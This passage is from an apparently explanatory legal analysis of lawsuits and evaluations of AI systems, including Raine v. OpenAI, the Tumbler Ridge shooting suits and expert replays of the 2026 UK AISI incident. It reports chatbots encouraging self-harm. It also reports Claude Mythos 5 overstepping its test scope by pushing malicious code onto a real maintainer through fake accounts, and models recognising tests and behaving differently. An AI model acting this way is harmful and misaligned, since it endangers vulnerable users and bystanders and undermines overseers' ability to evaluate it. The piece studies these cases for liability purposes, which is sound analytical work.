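OpenAI published these documents itself, so it can hardly dispute their wording, but it could contest the Raines' claim that it changed them to keep people talking. It could reply that ending the conversation would abandon someone in distress. The May 2024 text also told the model to encourage people to seek support and to explain how to reach crisis services, instructions that the family's lawyers left out of their opening summary.

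When OpenAI published the first Model Spec, it said it had not yet used the text in that form, although parts came from guidelines it had used in training. The Raines therefore need training records to show that either change affected the model Adam used.

The family points to changes in Adam's chats after February. He went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and his messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. The new rules might have caused this, or his condition might have been getting worse anyway. OpenAI's data on other users could help show which explanation is right. If self-harm conversations became longer across ChatGPT within days of the rule change, the family's account would be much more convincing.

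### The week of testing

The Raines also allege that Altman moved up GPT-4o's launch to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (complaint quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2025). The claim that OpenAI squeezed months of testing into a week resembles a 2024 *Washington Post* report that relied on unnamed staff. Later plaintiffs have repeated it. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes the one-week claim and an employee's remark about the launch party that also appeared in the *Post*. If both complaints rest on that article, the second adds no corroboration.

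The *Post*'s sources were talking about tests for catastrophic risks. A company could rush those tests and still properly test conversations about suicide, or the reverse, so the Raines need the schedule for the self-harm tests.

They also cite the system card for GPT-5, a report on safety tests that OpenAI published with the model in August 2025. PPC Land reported that GPT-4o handled self-harm content correctly in 100% of tests with a single prompt but only 73.5% of tests with longer dialogues. This fits the family's account that the model's safeguards weakened as the conversation went on. That month OpenAI also acknowledged cases "where content that should have been blocked wasn’t", according to Gizmodo, and said it was working to make its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. But both statements came after Adam's death, so neither can prove what OpenAI knew while he was alive.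 The 73.5% figure also depends on which dialogues OpenAI chose, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4o failed in a quarter of real conversations.

| Allegation in Raine | Where it comes from | What it supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT discouraged Adam from leaving a sign for others | Chat log | The product responded dangerously | The rest of the conversation |
| OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages | Moderation data, as described in the complaint | OpenAI could detect the danger | Whether anyone saw the flags, and what they were meant to trigger |
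| OpenAI loosened its rules on self-harm twice | OpenAI's published documents | OpenAI chose a different approach | Proof that the new rules changed the model he used |
| GPT-4o did worse in longer dialogues | OpenAI's GPT-5 system card | A weakness in the product | Results from before the launch |
| OpenAI cut safety testing to a week | Press reports citing unnamed staff | A rushed release | Proof that self-harm tests were cut |

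The case has moved slowly. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped it with 11 other ChatGPT suits in February and paused them all until a judge could take over the group. OpenAI had supported the grouping, and the Raines had opposed it. Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December the group had grown to 33 suits.

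One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes allegations that ChatGPT romanticised death and helped him schedule posts to appear after he died. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT about two months before his death, so the Habibs need evidence about how it tested a later model. The rushed week of testing in 2024 can hardly explain what a different model wrote two years later.

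### Linking neglect to a death

A family suing over a death has to prove that a defect or careless decision caused it. For some claims, the family also has to prove that the defendant knew or should have known about the danger. The two sides rarely dispute the harm, but they may argue over how much money the family should receive.

The Raines' product liability claims do not all require proof of neglect. Under one of California's tests for a defective design, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused an injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A jury could find ChatGPT defective even if OpenAI's staff had been careful, so a verdict for the Raines on that claim alone would not show that the company neglected safety. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, product liability law would not apply, and the families would have to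 prove carelessness.

Notice matters for the negligence claims and for the claim that OpenAI failed to warn users. Courts attribute to a company what its employees learn at work, but that rule doesn't directly cover what a classifier detects. A plaintiff would probably argue that a company that builds a system to detect suicidal users should know what the system detects. OpenAI could answer that it cannot have staff read every flagged conversation. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With that many users, it is hard to single out one account, but OpenAI would also have difficulty arguing that the danger was unforeseeable.

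Causation is likely to be the hardest part to prove. Under California law, the company's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one, but it need not be the only cause. OpenAI can use Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts to argue that he might have died anyway. Those thoughts do not defeat the claim on their own, because a careless defendant is generally liable for making a vulnerable person's condition worse, even if a healthier person would have been unharmed.

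The testing allegation requires a longer chain of causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 70% chance that OpenAI cut the self-harm tests, a 60% chance that full tests would have found the weakness, and a 60% chance that fixing it would have saved Adam's life. If each figure assumes the previous step is true, the chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. A plaintiff might still win on these numbers, because courts generally ask jurors whether each part of a claim is more likely than not and do not tell them to multiply. A reader who wants to know whether rushed testing led to a death needs the combined figure. Proving the middle step usually requires an expert who can reconstruct what better tests would have found.

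The chat logs give plaintiffs a more direct argument that largely avoids the question of what managers decided. If ChatGPT discouraged a boy from letting his family find out, a jury can consider whether that reply contributed to his death without knowing how long anyone tested the model.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A Florida case led to the first ruling on many of these arguments. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional personas. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, where the founders had previously built chatbots. Among other things, she alleged that Google had refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot because of safety concerns. Character Technologies said that it took users'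 safety seriously and had added protections for minors.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for her claims about ideas the characters expressed. She also allowed claims against Google, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

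Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death. Her ruling is useful to the Raines because it treats a chatbot's design as subject to product liability law, but California judges do not have to follow a federal trial judge in Florida.

Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states. They did not disclose the terms. A trial had been scheduled for that November.

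### The Tumbler Ridge suits

On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) puts the number of injured at 27. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT after her descriptions of gun violence triggered a flag in June 2025. Staff discussed alerting the police but chose not to, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. She later opened a second account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

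Seven families sued OpenAI in California on 29 April (Field, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*, 2026). Thirty people who had been at the school sued on 2 September, and the government of British Columbia sued in October. The families and survivors accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding the shooter. In the September suits, they allege that the company made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School*, 2026). They also say that executives put OpenAI's public image ahead of public safety (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

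These plaintiffs have a stronger argument about notice than the Raines, because people at OpenAI looked at the account and discussed what to do. It is less clear what they saw in June 2025. OpenAI said after the shooting that the account had not shown a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, its threshold for telling the police. The most useful evidence would be staff messages showing who wanted to call the police, who overruled them and whether anyone mentioned publicity. If nobody could tell whom she might attack or when, the decision not to call looks more like a difficult judgment that turned out badly.

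Altman later wrote in a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police to the banned account. The letter confirms that the company knew about the account and did not report it, but does not establish whether the law required a warning.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing in September that they belong in British Columbia, as Proctor (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. The location could matter a great deal to the plaintiffs because Canadian courts cap awards for pain and suffering. A dismissal on this ground would not decide whether OpenAI was careless.

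A less redacted version of another OpenAI motion, filed weeks earlier, became public on 7 December. In it, the company accused the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It said ChatGPT had refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI also disputed that updates in autumn 2025 had made violent content easier to get. It said that the shooter complained about the new version after several cautious replies, and that her use fell by more than 90%.

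The 1,800 refusals could help either side. They suggest that the safeguards often worked, but they also mean that one person made more than 1,800 requests that OpenAI's own system classified as unacceptable. The plaintiffs' lawyers will want to know how many came before the ban and how many after she returned. If she received even one answer that helped her plan the attack, the refusals would not excuse it.

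### Misuse and intervening causes

In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. Its terms barred anyone under 18 from using it without a parent's permission, and barred all users from seeking help with self-harm or bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards. In California, misuse generally defeats a product claim only if it was so unusual that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. A classifier built to detect talk of suicide is good evidence that OpenAI foresaw such talk. A jury may still reduce an award if the user was partly at fault.

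The terms are of little help against people who never agreed to them. Suzanne Adams's son killed her and then himself. The bank that is executor of her estate and a plaintiff on the son's side have each sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that she was plotting against him. Courthouse News reported that the bank's complaint quoted conversations the son had posted on social media. An outsider usually has only the excerpts a user chose to share, so the bank depends more than the Raines do on the company's full record. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported in April that a federal judge had refused to dismiss or pause the case from the son's side. The judge was deciding whether it duplicated cases in state court and did not rule on OpenAI's liability.

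Defendants also argue that a suicide or a crime is a separate decision that breaks the chain of causation. American courts traditionally accepted this argument for most suicides. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court allowed an exception if the defendant's carelessness caused a mental condition that left the person unable to resist the impulse to commit suicide. The court was readier to hold defendants responsible if they had intentionally caused serious distress, which may be one reason the Raines now allege intent.

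OpenAI can cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which California's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a professional. The court was reluctant to impose a therapist's duties on non-therapists. But the Nally family mainly complained that the pastors had done too little, while the Raines allege that ChatGPT supplied harmful information and encouragement.

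People generally have no legal duty to stop a stranger's crime. California made an exception for therapists in *Tarasoff* (1976), which state law now limits to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. In the shooting cases, OpenAI argues that it has no comparable duty. The plaintiffs have a better chance if they can show that ChatGPT made the attack more likely, because someone who helps create a danger usually owes a duty of care to those it threatens. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) is also an obstacle to the claim that OpenAI aided the shooter, because the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by failing to keep a terrorist group off their platforms.

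OpenAI uses similar arguments in a suit by the widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be harder to make in a California stalking case, where the plaintiff alleges that OpenAI flagged her stalker's account for activity involving weapons of mass casualty and suspended it, and that a human team reviewed and restored it the next day. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reported that she had also complained to OpenAI about him, and that the company called her complaint "extremely serious and troubling". If that is accurate, a named person in danger warned OpenAI, which is closer to the situation in *Tarasoff*.

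### Free speech and platform immunity

The First Amendment limits lawsuits over words. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeal court dismissed a suit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide. The court held that the song was protected expression and was not aimed at producing an immediate suicide. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), however, the state's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest led teenagers to race each other on the roads, killing another driver. The court rejected the station's free speech defence and its argument that the teenagers' reckless driving broke the chain of causation.

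A chatbot conversation has something in common with each case. It consists of words, as a song does, but a song is the same for every listener, and ChatGPT was replying to one boy who had told it about his plans. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway avoided the comparison by saying she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that Character.AI's output was speech, though she accepted that the company could raise its users' right to receive speech. The widow in the Florida State University case is contesting the same defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Even if a court decides that chatbot replies are speech, it could allow claims about age checks or about what a company does with its own safety flags.

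Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why a person defamed in a Facebook post usually cannot sue Facebook. OpenAI invoked the law in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit. The protection may not cover ChatGPT's replies, because ChatGPT composes them itself. OpenAI could respond that the model assembles them from other people's writing and the user's prompts.

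*Garcia* did not resolve this, because Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss. The closest guidance for federal judges in California is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which an appeals court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. Their claim concerned Snap's own design rather than anything a user had posted.

### Privacy and calls to the police

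A company that reports users to the police may expose many harmless people to investigation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest will flag 90 dangerous users and about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged users would be dangerous. This is a good reason not to call the police over an automated flag, but a weaker one once staff have read the conversations.

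The Stored Communications Act restricts the disclosure of private electronic messages, but it lets a provider give them to the authorities if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency threatens someone's life. OpenAI could therefore argue that privacy justifies a high threshold for warning the authorities, but it probably could not argue that American law prohibited every warning.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley considered OpenAI's request to keep the shooter's conversations out of public filings in the Tumbler Ridge cases. OpenAI cited a Canadian police investigation, the Stored Communications Act and British Columbia's privacy law, but Corley found none of these sufficient. According to Bot Mutiny, she noted that the Canadian police had not asked for secrecy, and held that OpenAI had not shown that the Act covers ChatGPT or that the company could not consent to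 disclosure. She allowed narrow redactions, including for operational guidance on weapons. Her order concerned public access, and she did not decide whether privacy justified OpenAI's silence in 2025. The parties still had to negotiate over the complete logs.

### The state suits

State attorneys general can avoid much of the argument over causation. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each announced a suit in state court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) says the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims of safety, especially to parents. The states give examples of ChatGPT encouraging delusions, offering dangerous medical advice and failing to discourage suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without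 proper consent.

To win a consumer protection claim, a state generally has to prove that OpenAI misled people, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Chat logs then serve mainly as examples of behaviour that contradicts OpenAI's advertising. Free speech is a weaker defence against such a claim because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. Section 230 does not cover a company's own statements about its product.

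The states directly allege neglect, saying that OpenAI hurried from one release to the next without enough testing and that whistleblowers and other insiders had made the dangers known. They also cite the break-in at Hugging Face, and Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. But the eight complaints share the same lawyers and long identical passages, so they should not count as eight independent investigations. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. In early December, the October suits were less than two months old and Florida's was about six months old.

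### What a settlement leaves open

The *Garcia* settlement ended the case before a jury could hear evidence of what Character Technologies and Google had known, so the allegations that the judge assumed to be true in May 2025 remain unproven. Evidence rules generally prevent another plaintiff from using the settlement to prove that the companies were at fault.

Even if the settlement amount were public, it would not show whether anyone had skipped a safety test. A company that sees a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 million has an expected loss of $10 million, plus legal fees. It might sensibly offer a family $8 million while believing that it will probably win. The family might accept because a trial would expose their child's private conversations to strangers, or because they need the money now.

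Refusing to settle is no more informative than settling. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI caused the September suits by walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI may have expected to win, or the two sides may have been unable to agree on an amount. Outsiders cannot tell which, because mediation is normally confidential. But the suits have led to a public dispute over the chat records, which a successful mediation might have kept private.

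## Expert testimony and technical reconstruction

A plaintiff can use a company's files to prove that it skipped a test. If the case relies on that omission, the plaintiff also has to persuade a jury that the test would probably have revealed the danger and that the company would then have prevented the harm. The Raines face this problem with the self-harm tests they say OpenAI cut. A skipped test leaves no results, and other documents rarely settle these questions, so both sides hire experts.

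An expert can calculate how likely a test was to catch a fault. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply in 1% of conversations of a certain kind. A test of 100 such conversations has a 63% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a test of 300 has a 95% chance. If the fault appears in only one conversation in a thousand, a test of 100 has about a 10% chance of catching it. The expert therefore has to estimate how often the released model failed and whether testers would have tried the right kind of conversation. Staff also have to act on what they find. OpenAI's responders traced an alert to its source on 27 June and let the test continue.

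### Putting a price on delay

Even an effective test might have cost more than a careful company would pay. Learned Hand's formula compares that cost, *B*, with the expected harm, *P* × *L*. For a delayed release, *P* is how much the delay would have reduced the probability of harm, which is usually less than the full probability.

In a hypothetical case, six more weeks of testing would cost a developer $120 million, and the accident its staff fear would cause $40 billion in harm. The tests have a 50% chance of finding the fault, and a fix would work 80% of the time, so the delay would remove 40% of the risk. Three experts disagree about how likely the accident was without the extra testing.

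| Estimated chance of the accident | Risk removed by the delay | Expected harm avoided | Careless to skip a $120 million delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.04% | $16 million | No |
| 1 in 200 | 0.2% | $80 million | No |
| 1 in 50 | 0.8% | $320 million | Yes |

The answer changes at 0.75%, and past releases help little in measuring a probability that small. If developers had released 60 comparable models without a catastrophe, that record would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any risk up to about 5% per release, so all three experts could cite it. Ruling out a risk of 0.75% would take about 400 releases without a catastrophe, and by then the early models would be poor evidence about the newest one.

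Experts then rely on judgment, which is hard to cross-examine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its conclusions mostly in words, rating one kind of hidden misbehaviour "very unlikely" and the expected harm from known problems "low". A lawyer could ask whether "very unlikely" means 1 in 50 or 1 in 1,000, and in the example above the answer would decide the case.

The size of the loss is also uncertain, and it can rise even as the probability falls, because more capable models can do more harm when they fail. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic described its Mythos Preview model as apparently its best-behaved to date and also the one with the greatest risk from misbehaviour.

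A company's lost sales can overstate *B*, even though *B* looks easier to measure. If customers buy a competitor's model during the delay, the competitor gains much of what the company loses, and a plaintiff's economist might argue that society lost little. The company could respond that the competitor's model was no safer, so the delay also removed less risk.

Jurors do not have to calculate whether a safety measure was worth its cost. Under California's standard instruction, they consider what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. A company that made the calculation in advance may even be worse off at trial. In experiments published in 2000, the economist Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish companies more heavily for having weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save.

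### Custom, standards and a company's own rules

Because the probabilities are so uncertain, lawyers often argue about what other developers did. Falling short of common practice is good evidence of carelessness, since it suggests that the precaution was affordable and that competitors thought it necessary. Following common practice helps a defendant less. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, even though the industry had not generally adopted them.

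In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents internet access during cybersecurity tests and switched off the developers' safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the internet access as standard for AISI's cyber testing at the time. In an earlier assessment of separate incidents, Anthropic said it was also standard to run cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards used on released models. A defendant could therefore show that it had followed custom. A plaintiff could reply that the custom was careless, because a tester who removes a model's protections has more reason to isolate it.

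UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after some agents attacked outsiders. It tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and resumed most testing about two months after disclosing the incident (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). An expert could use this timeline to estimate how long such precautions take, though a developer with different systems might need more or less time. The rules on repairs made after an accident would also limit how a plaintiff could use the evidence against whoever made the changes.

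An expert can cite published standards as evidence of good practice, such as the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that NIST, the US standards agency, issued in 2023. The framework recommends that organisations measure and manage risks but does not specify how many conversations to test before a release. A law can be more decisive. In California, breaking a safety law creates a presumption of negligence if the violation caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent, and the injured person was someone it was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption.

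A company's own safety rules are also evidence of reasonable care. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that a jury could consider an employer's safety rules as such evidence. However, the rules do not set the legal standard. A developer may have been careful even if it ran only four of the five rounds of testing it promised, and it may have been negligent if it did no testing, even if it had promised none.

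### How an expert would replay an incident

Engineers investigating a crash can test the same type of brake with and without the missing part. An AI expert can run a similar comparison hundreds of times, because a model's developer can keep an exact copy of the model.

To reconstruct an incident, an expert needs the version of the model involved, its instructions and settings, the tools it could use and the full record of what happened. The expert replays the incident many times from a point shortly before the harmful act, because the same model can respond differently to identical input. The expert then repeats these runs with the missing safeguard added and nothing else changed. If the harmful act occurs much less often, the safeguard would probably have helped.

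### The July 2026 incident with Claude Mythos 5

UK AISI asked AI agents to solve a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. In August it reported that in 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

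The institute published its reconstruction on 23 October. When the full record of an agent's work grows too long, software summarises it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They ran nine versions 25 times each. Another program supplied realistic responses, so nothing the model did reached the internet.

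With about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

This helps show what a skipped test might have found. A tester who only questioned Mythos 5 about right and wrong could have missed the danger. To see how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and measured how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. At that rate, three runs would have a 94% chance of exposing the problem.

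But the researchers wrote those challenges after the incident, when they knew what to look for. Anthropic had deployed Mythos 5 in June, and a jury would have to decide whether a careful developer would have thought of such a test by then. Such testing was clearly practical by September. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes similar simulations that the institute ran on OpenAI's model before its public release.

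### Anthropic's replays and the choice of starting point

Anthropic's own analysis, published the same day, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). When the company restarted the run from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays. The rate dropped to 13% when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the model's existing reasoning. Once the attack had begun, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the transcript made clear that the developers were real. Anthropic suggested that a kind of "momentum" had built up.

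A court would want to know the probability that a safeguard would have prevented an attack that happened. A common estimate is the fall in the attack rate divided by the original rate. Early in the run, that is (83 − 13) ÷ 83, or 84%.

| Where the replay starts | What the researchers changed | Attack rate without and with the change | Estimated share of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run (Anthropic) | Edited the model's reasoning to note possible harm to real people | 83% and 13% | 84% |
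| Just before the malicious submission (AISI) | Added an instruction not to attack to a summary with 16 clarifications | 100% and 12% | 88% |
| Middle or late in the attack (Anthropic) | Edited the transcript to show that the developers were real | 98% and 95% | 3% |

US courts have used the same arithmetic in cases about drugs and chemicals. If exposure more than doubles the rate of an illness, more than half of the cases among exposed people would not have occurred without the exposure, which fits the "more likely than not" standard. Two of the changes easily pass that test, and one falls far short of it.

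An expert could therefore reach almost any conclusion by choosing where to start the replay. It should start when the missing safeguard would have acted. Early replays are relevant if a plaintiff alleges that the developer should have trained the model to consider bystanders before it acts, but much less relevant if the alleged failure is the lack of a monitor that would have warned the model halfway through. Even the figure from the early replays may overstate a safeguard's effect, because a developer cannot edit a model's reasoning every time it is about to make a mistake, and a standing instruction or different training might work less well.

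### What the replays left uncertain

Anthropic and AISI both found that newer Anthropic models attacked much less often. In AISI's simulated challenges, Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. A plaintiff might offer this as proof that a safer design was possible. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic suggested better training may have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the models were behaving well because they had recognised a test. If that is why they behaved well, the results are poor evidence of a safer design.

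The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that in a different set of Anthropic simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs. An expert who quoted either the 0.3% or the 30% alone would mislead a jury.

Neither set of replays shows how the released product would have behaved, because the researchers left the cyber safeguards off. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5, a model it sells to the public, would have flagged the conduct immediately. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the behaviour arose because training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusions let it finish its task, but they lacked the information about its training to confirm this.

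AISI also contributed to the incident. The instructions for some runs mistakenly prohibited the intended solution, and the institute acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. If someone had been hurt, a California court could have divided responsibility between tester and developer. Replaying the run with corrected instructions would help an expert separate the two causes.

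### Problems with the evidence

A plaintiff may sue years after a company has withdrawn the model. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. An expert also needs the instructions and filters that were in use on the day of the incident. A plaintiff's lawyer should ask the company to preserve all three as early as possible.

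Running too few replays can give a misleading result by chance. If a model misbehaves 5% of the time, a set of 25 runs has about a 28% chance of showing no misbehaviour. AISI's result of 3 in 25 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%. That range is far enough below 100% to show that the instruction worked, but too wide to determine how often it would fail.

Running more replays does not stop models from recognising a test. The institute left GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay findings for this reason, and in the simulated challenges the model's reasoning described the results it was getting as fabricated in 89% of runs. Mythos 5 was a better subject because it raised the possibility of an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs. The problem may be getting worse. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*,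 a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), notes that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of Anthropic's behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, and that the company barely estimated how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. An expert cannot correct for the effect without that estimate.

Outsiders also depend on the company for access. AISI's team saw the models' complete reasoning, and it agreed with Anthropic that only a few researchers on each side would see unredacted transcripts. Other outside reviewers have had less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on the company's report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. A litigant can ask a judge for more access. Federal and California discovery rules allow a party to test or sample relevant items, though a judge might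 require the plaintiff's expert to work on the developer's machines to protect the developer's secrets.

Each side pays its own experts and usually chooses people likely to help it. A jury may discount Stuart Russell's opinions in Musk's case because he was paid $5,000 an hour, though the fee does not make them wrong. Replays offer some protection against this bias because the other side can rerun them and look for hidden choices. For example, AISI used an Anthropic model, Opus 5, both to run the simulations and to classify the results. A lawyer would ask whether a different classifier, or people reading a sample by hand, would have counted the same runs as attacks. Judges can appoint a neutral expert but rarely do.

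### How judges screen experts

A federal judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury, rests on enough facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested asking whether others can test the method and have reviewed it, what its error rate is, and whether the field accepts it. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide.

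Expert testimony that an instruction reduced attacks from 25 of 25 runs to 3 of 25 has a good chance of being admitted, because the opposing expert can check the work. Testimony based only on experience that a release carried a 1-in-50 chance of catastrophe is much more vulnerable to exclusion. Both could be challenged on general acceptance, since UK AISI calls tests for misalignment "nascent" and considers them much harder than tests of what a model can do.

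In *Sargon v. University of Southern California* (2012), the California Supreme Court told judges to exclude expert opinions that are speculative or rest on material an expert could not reasonably rely on. *People v. Kelly* (1976) separately requires that the relevant scientific community generally accept a new scientific technique. The court said in *People v. Duenas* (2012) that this requirement applies to new techniques behind computer simulations offered as evidence, but not to animations that only illustrate a witness's testimony. A replay with invented responses from the outside world looks much more like a simulation, so a California judge could exclude it even if a federal judge would admit it.

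Courts in both systems also generally require an experiment offered as a re-creation to resemble the original event in the ways that matter. AISI's replays would face an objection because the original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people, and the researchers replaced them with neutral wording before every run. This made the summary more accurate but the replay less faithful to the original event. The objection might only reduce the weight a jury gives the results, because Mythos 5 continued to attack even without wording that could have suggested the people were simulated.

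### Can courts judge frontier safety?

Legal scholars disagree about how well negligence law suits this kind of dispute. In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey expected existing law to apply. They concluded that developers who do not follow industry-leading safety practices may substantially increase their exposure to liability, though they found considerable uncertainty about how courts would rule. On this view, a court can compare a developer with its most careful competitors without resolving the underlying scientific questions.

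Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, is more doubtful that the field has settled standards to apply. His *AI Malpractice* (2024) argues for starting with strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful. Later, ordinary negligence would apply where experts had come to agree on basic precautions. Matters still in dispute would fall under a standard like the one for doctors, which allows a range of accepted professional practices. Under that standard, following industry custom would be a much stronger defence than it was for the tugboat owners.

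Gabriel Weil, also a law professor, worries about harms too large for any company to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposed strict liability for advanced AI, and punitive damages when a smaller accident could easily have become a catastrophe. This would give developers a reason to look for precautions that no plaintiff's expert had thought of. However, a jury would have to estimate how close the accident came to catastrophe, and the three experts in the earlier example would disagree about that too.

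The disagreement matters less for narrow disputes. A jury can decide whether OpenAI should have applied its existing monitors to the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because both the precaution and the gap are known. Deciding whether a developer should have released a powerful model at all is much harder, since the answer may depend on a probability that nobody can measure. Strict liability would remove that question, but the plaintiff would still have to prove that the model caused the injury.

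## Companies' published safety promises as evidence

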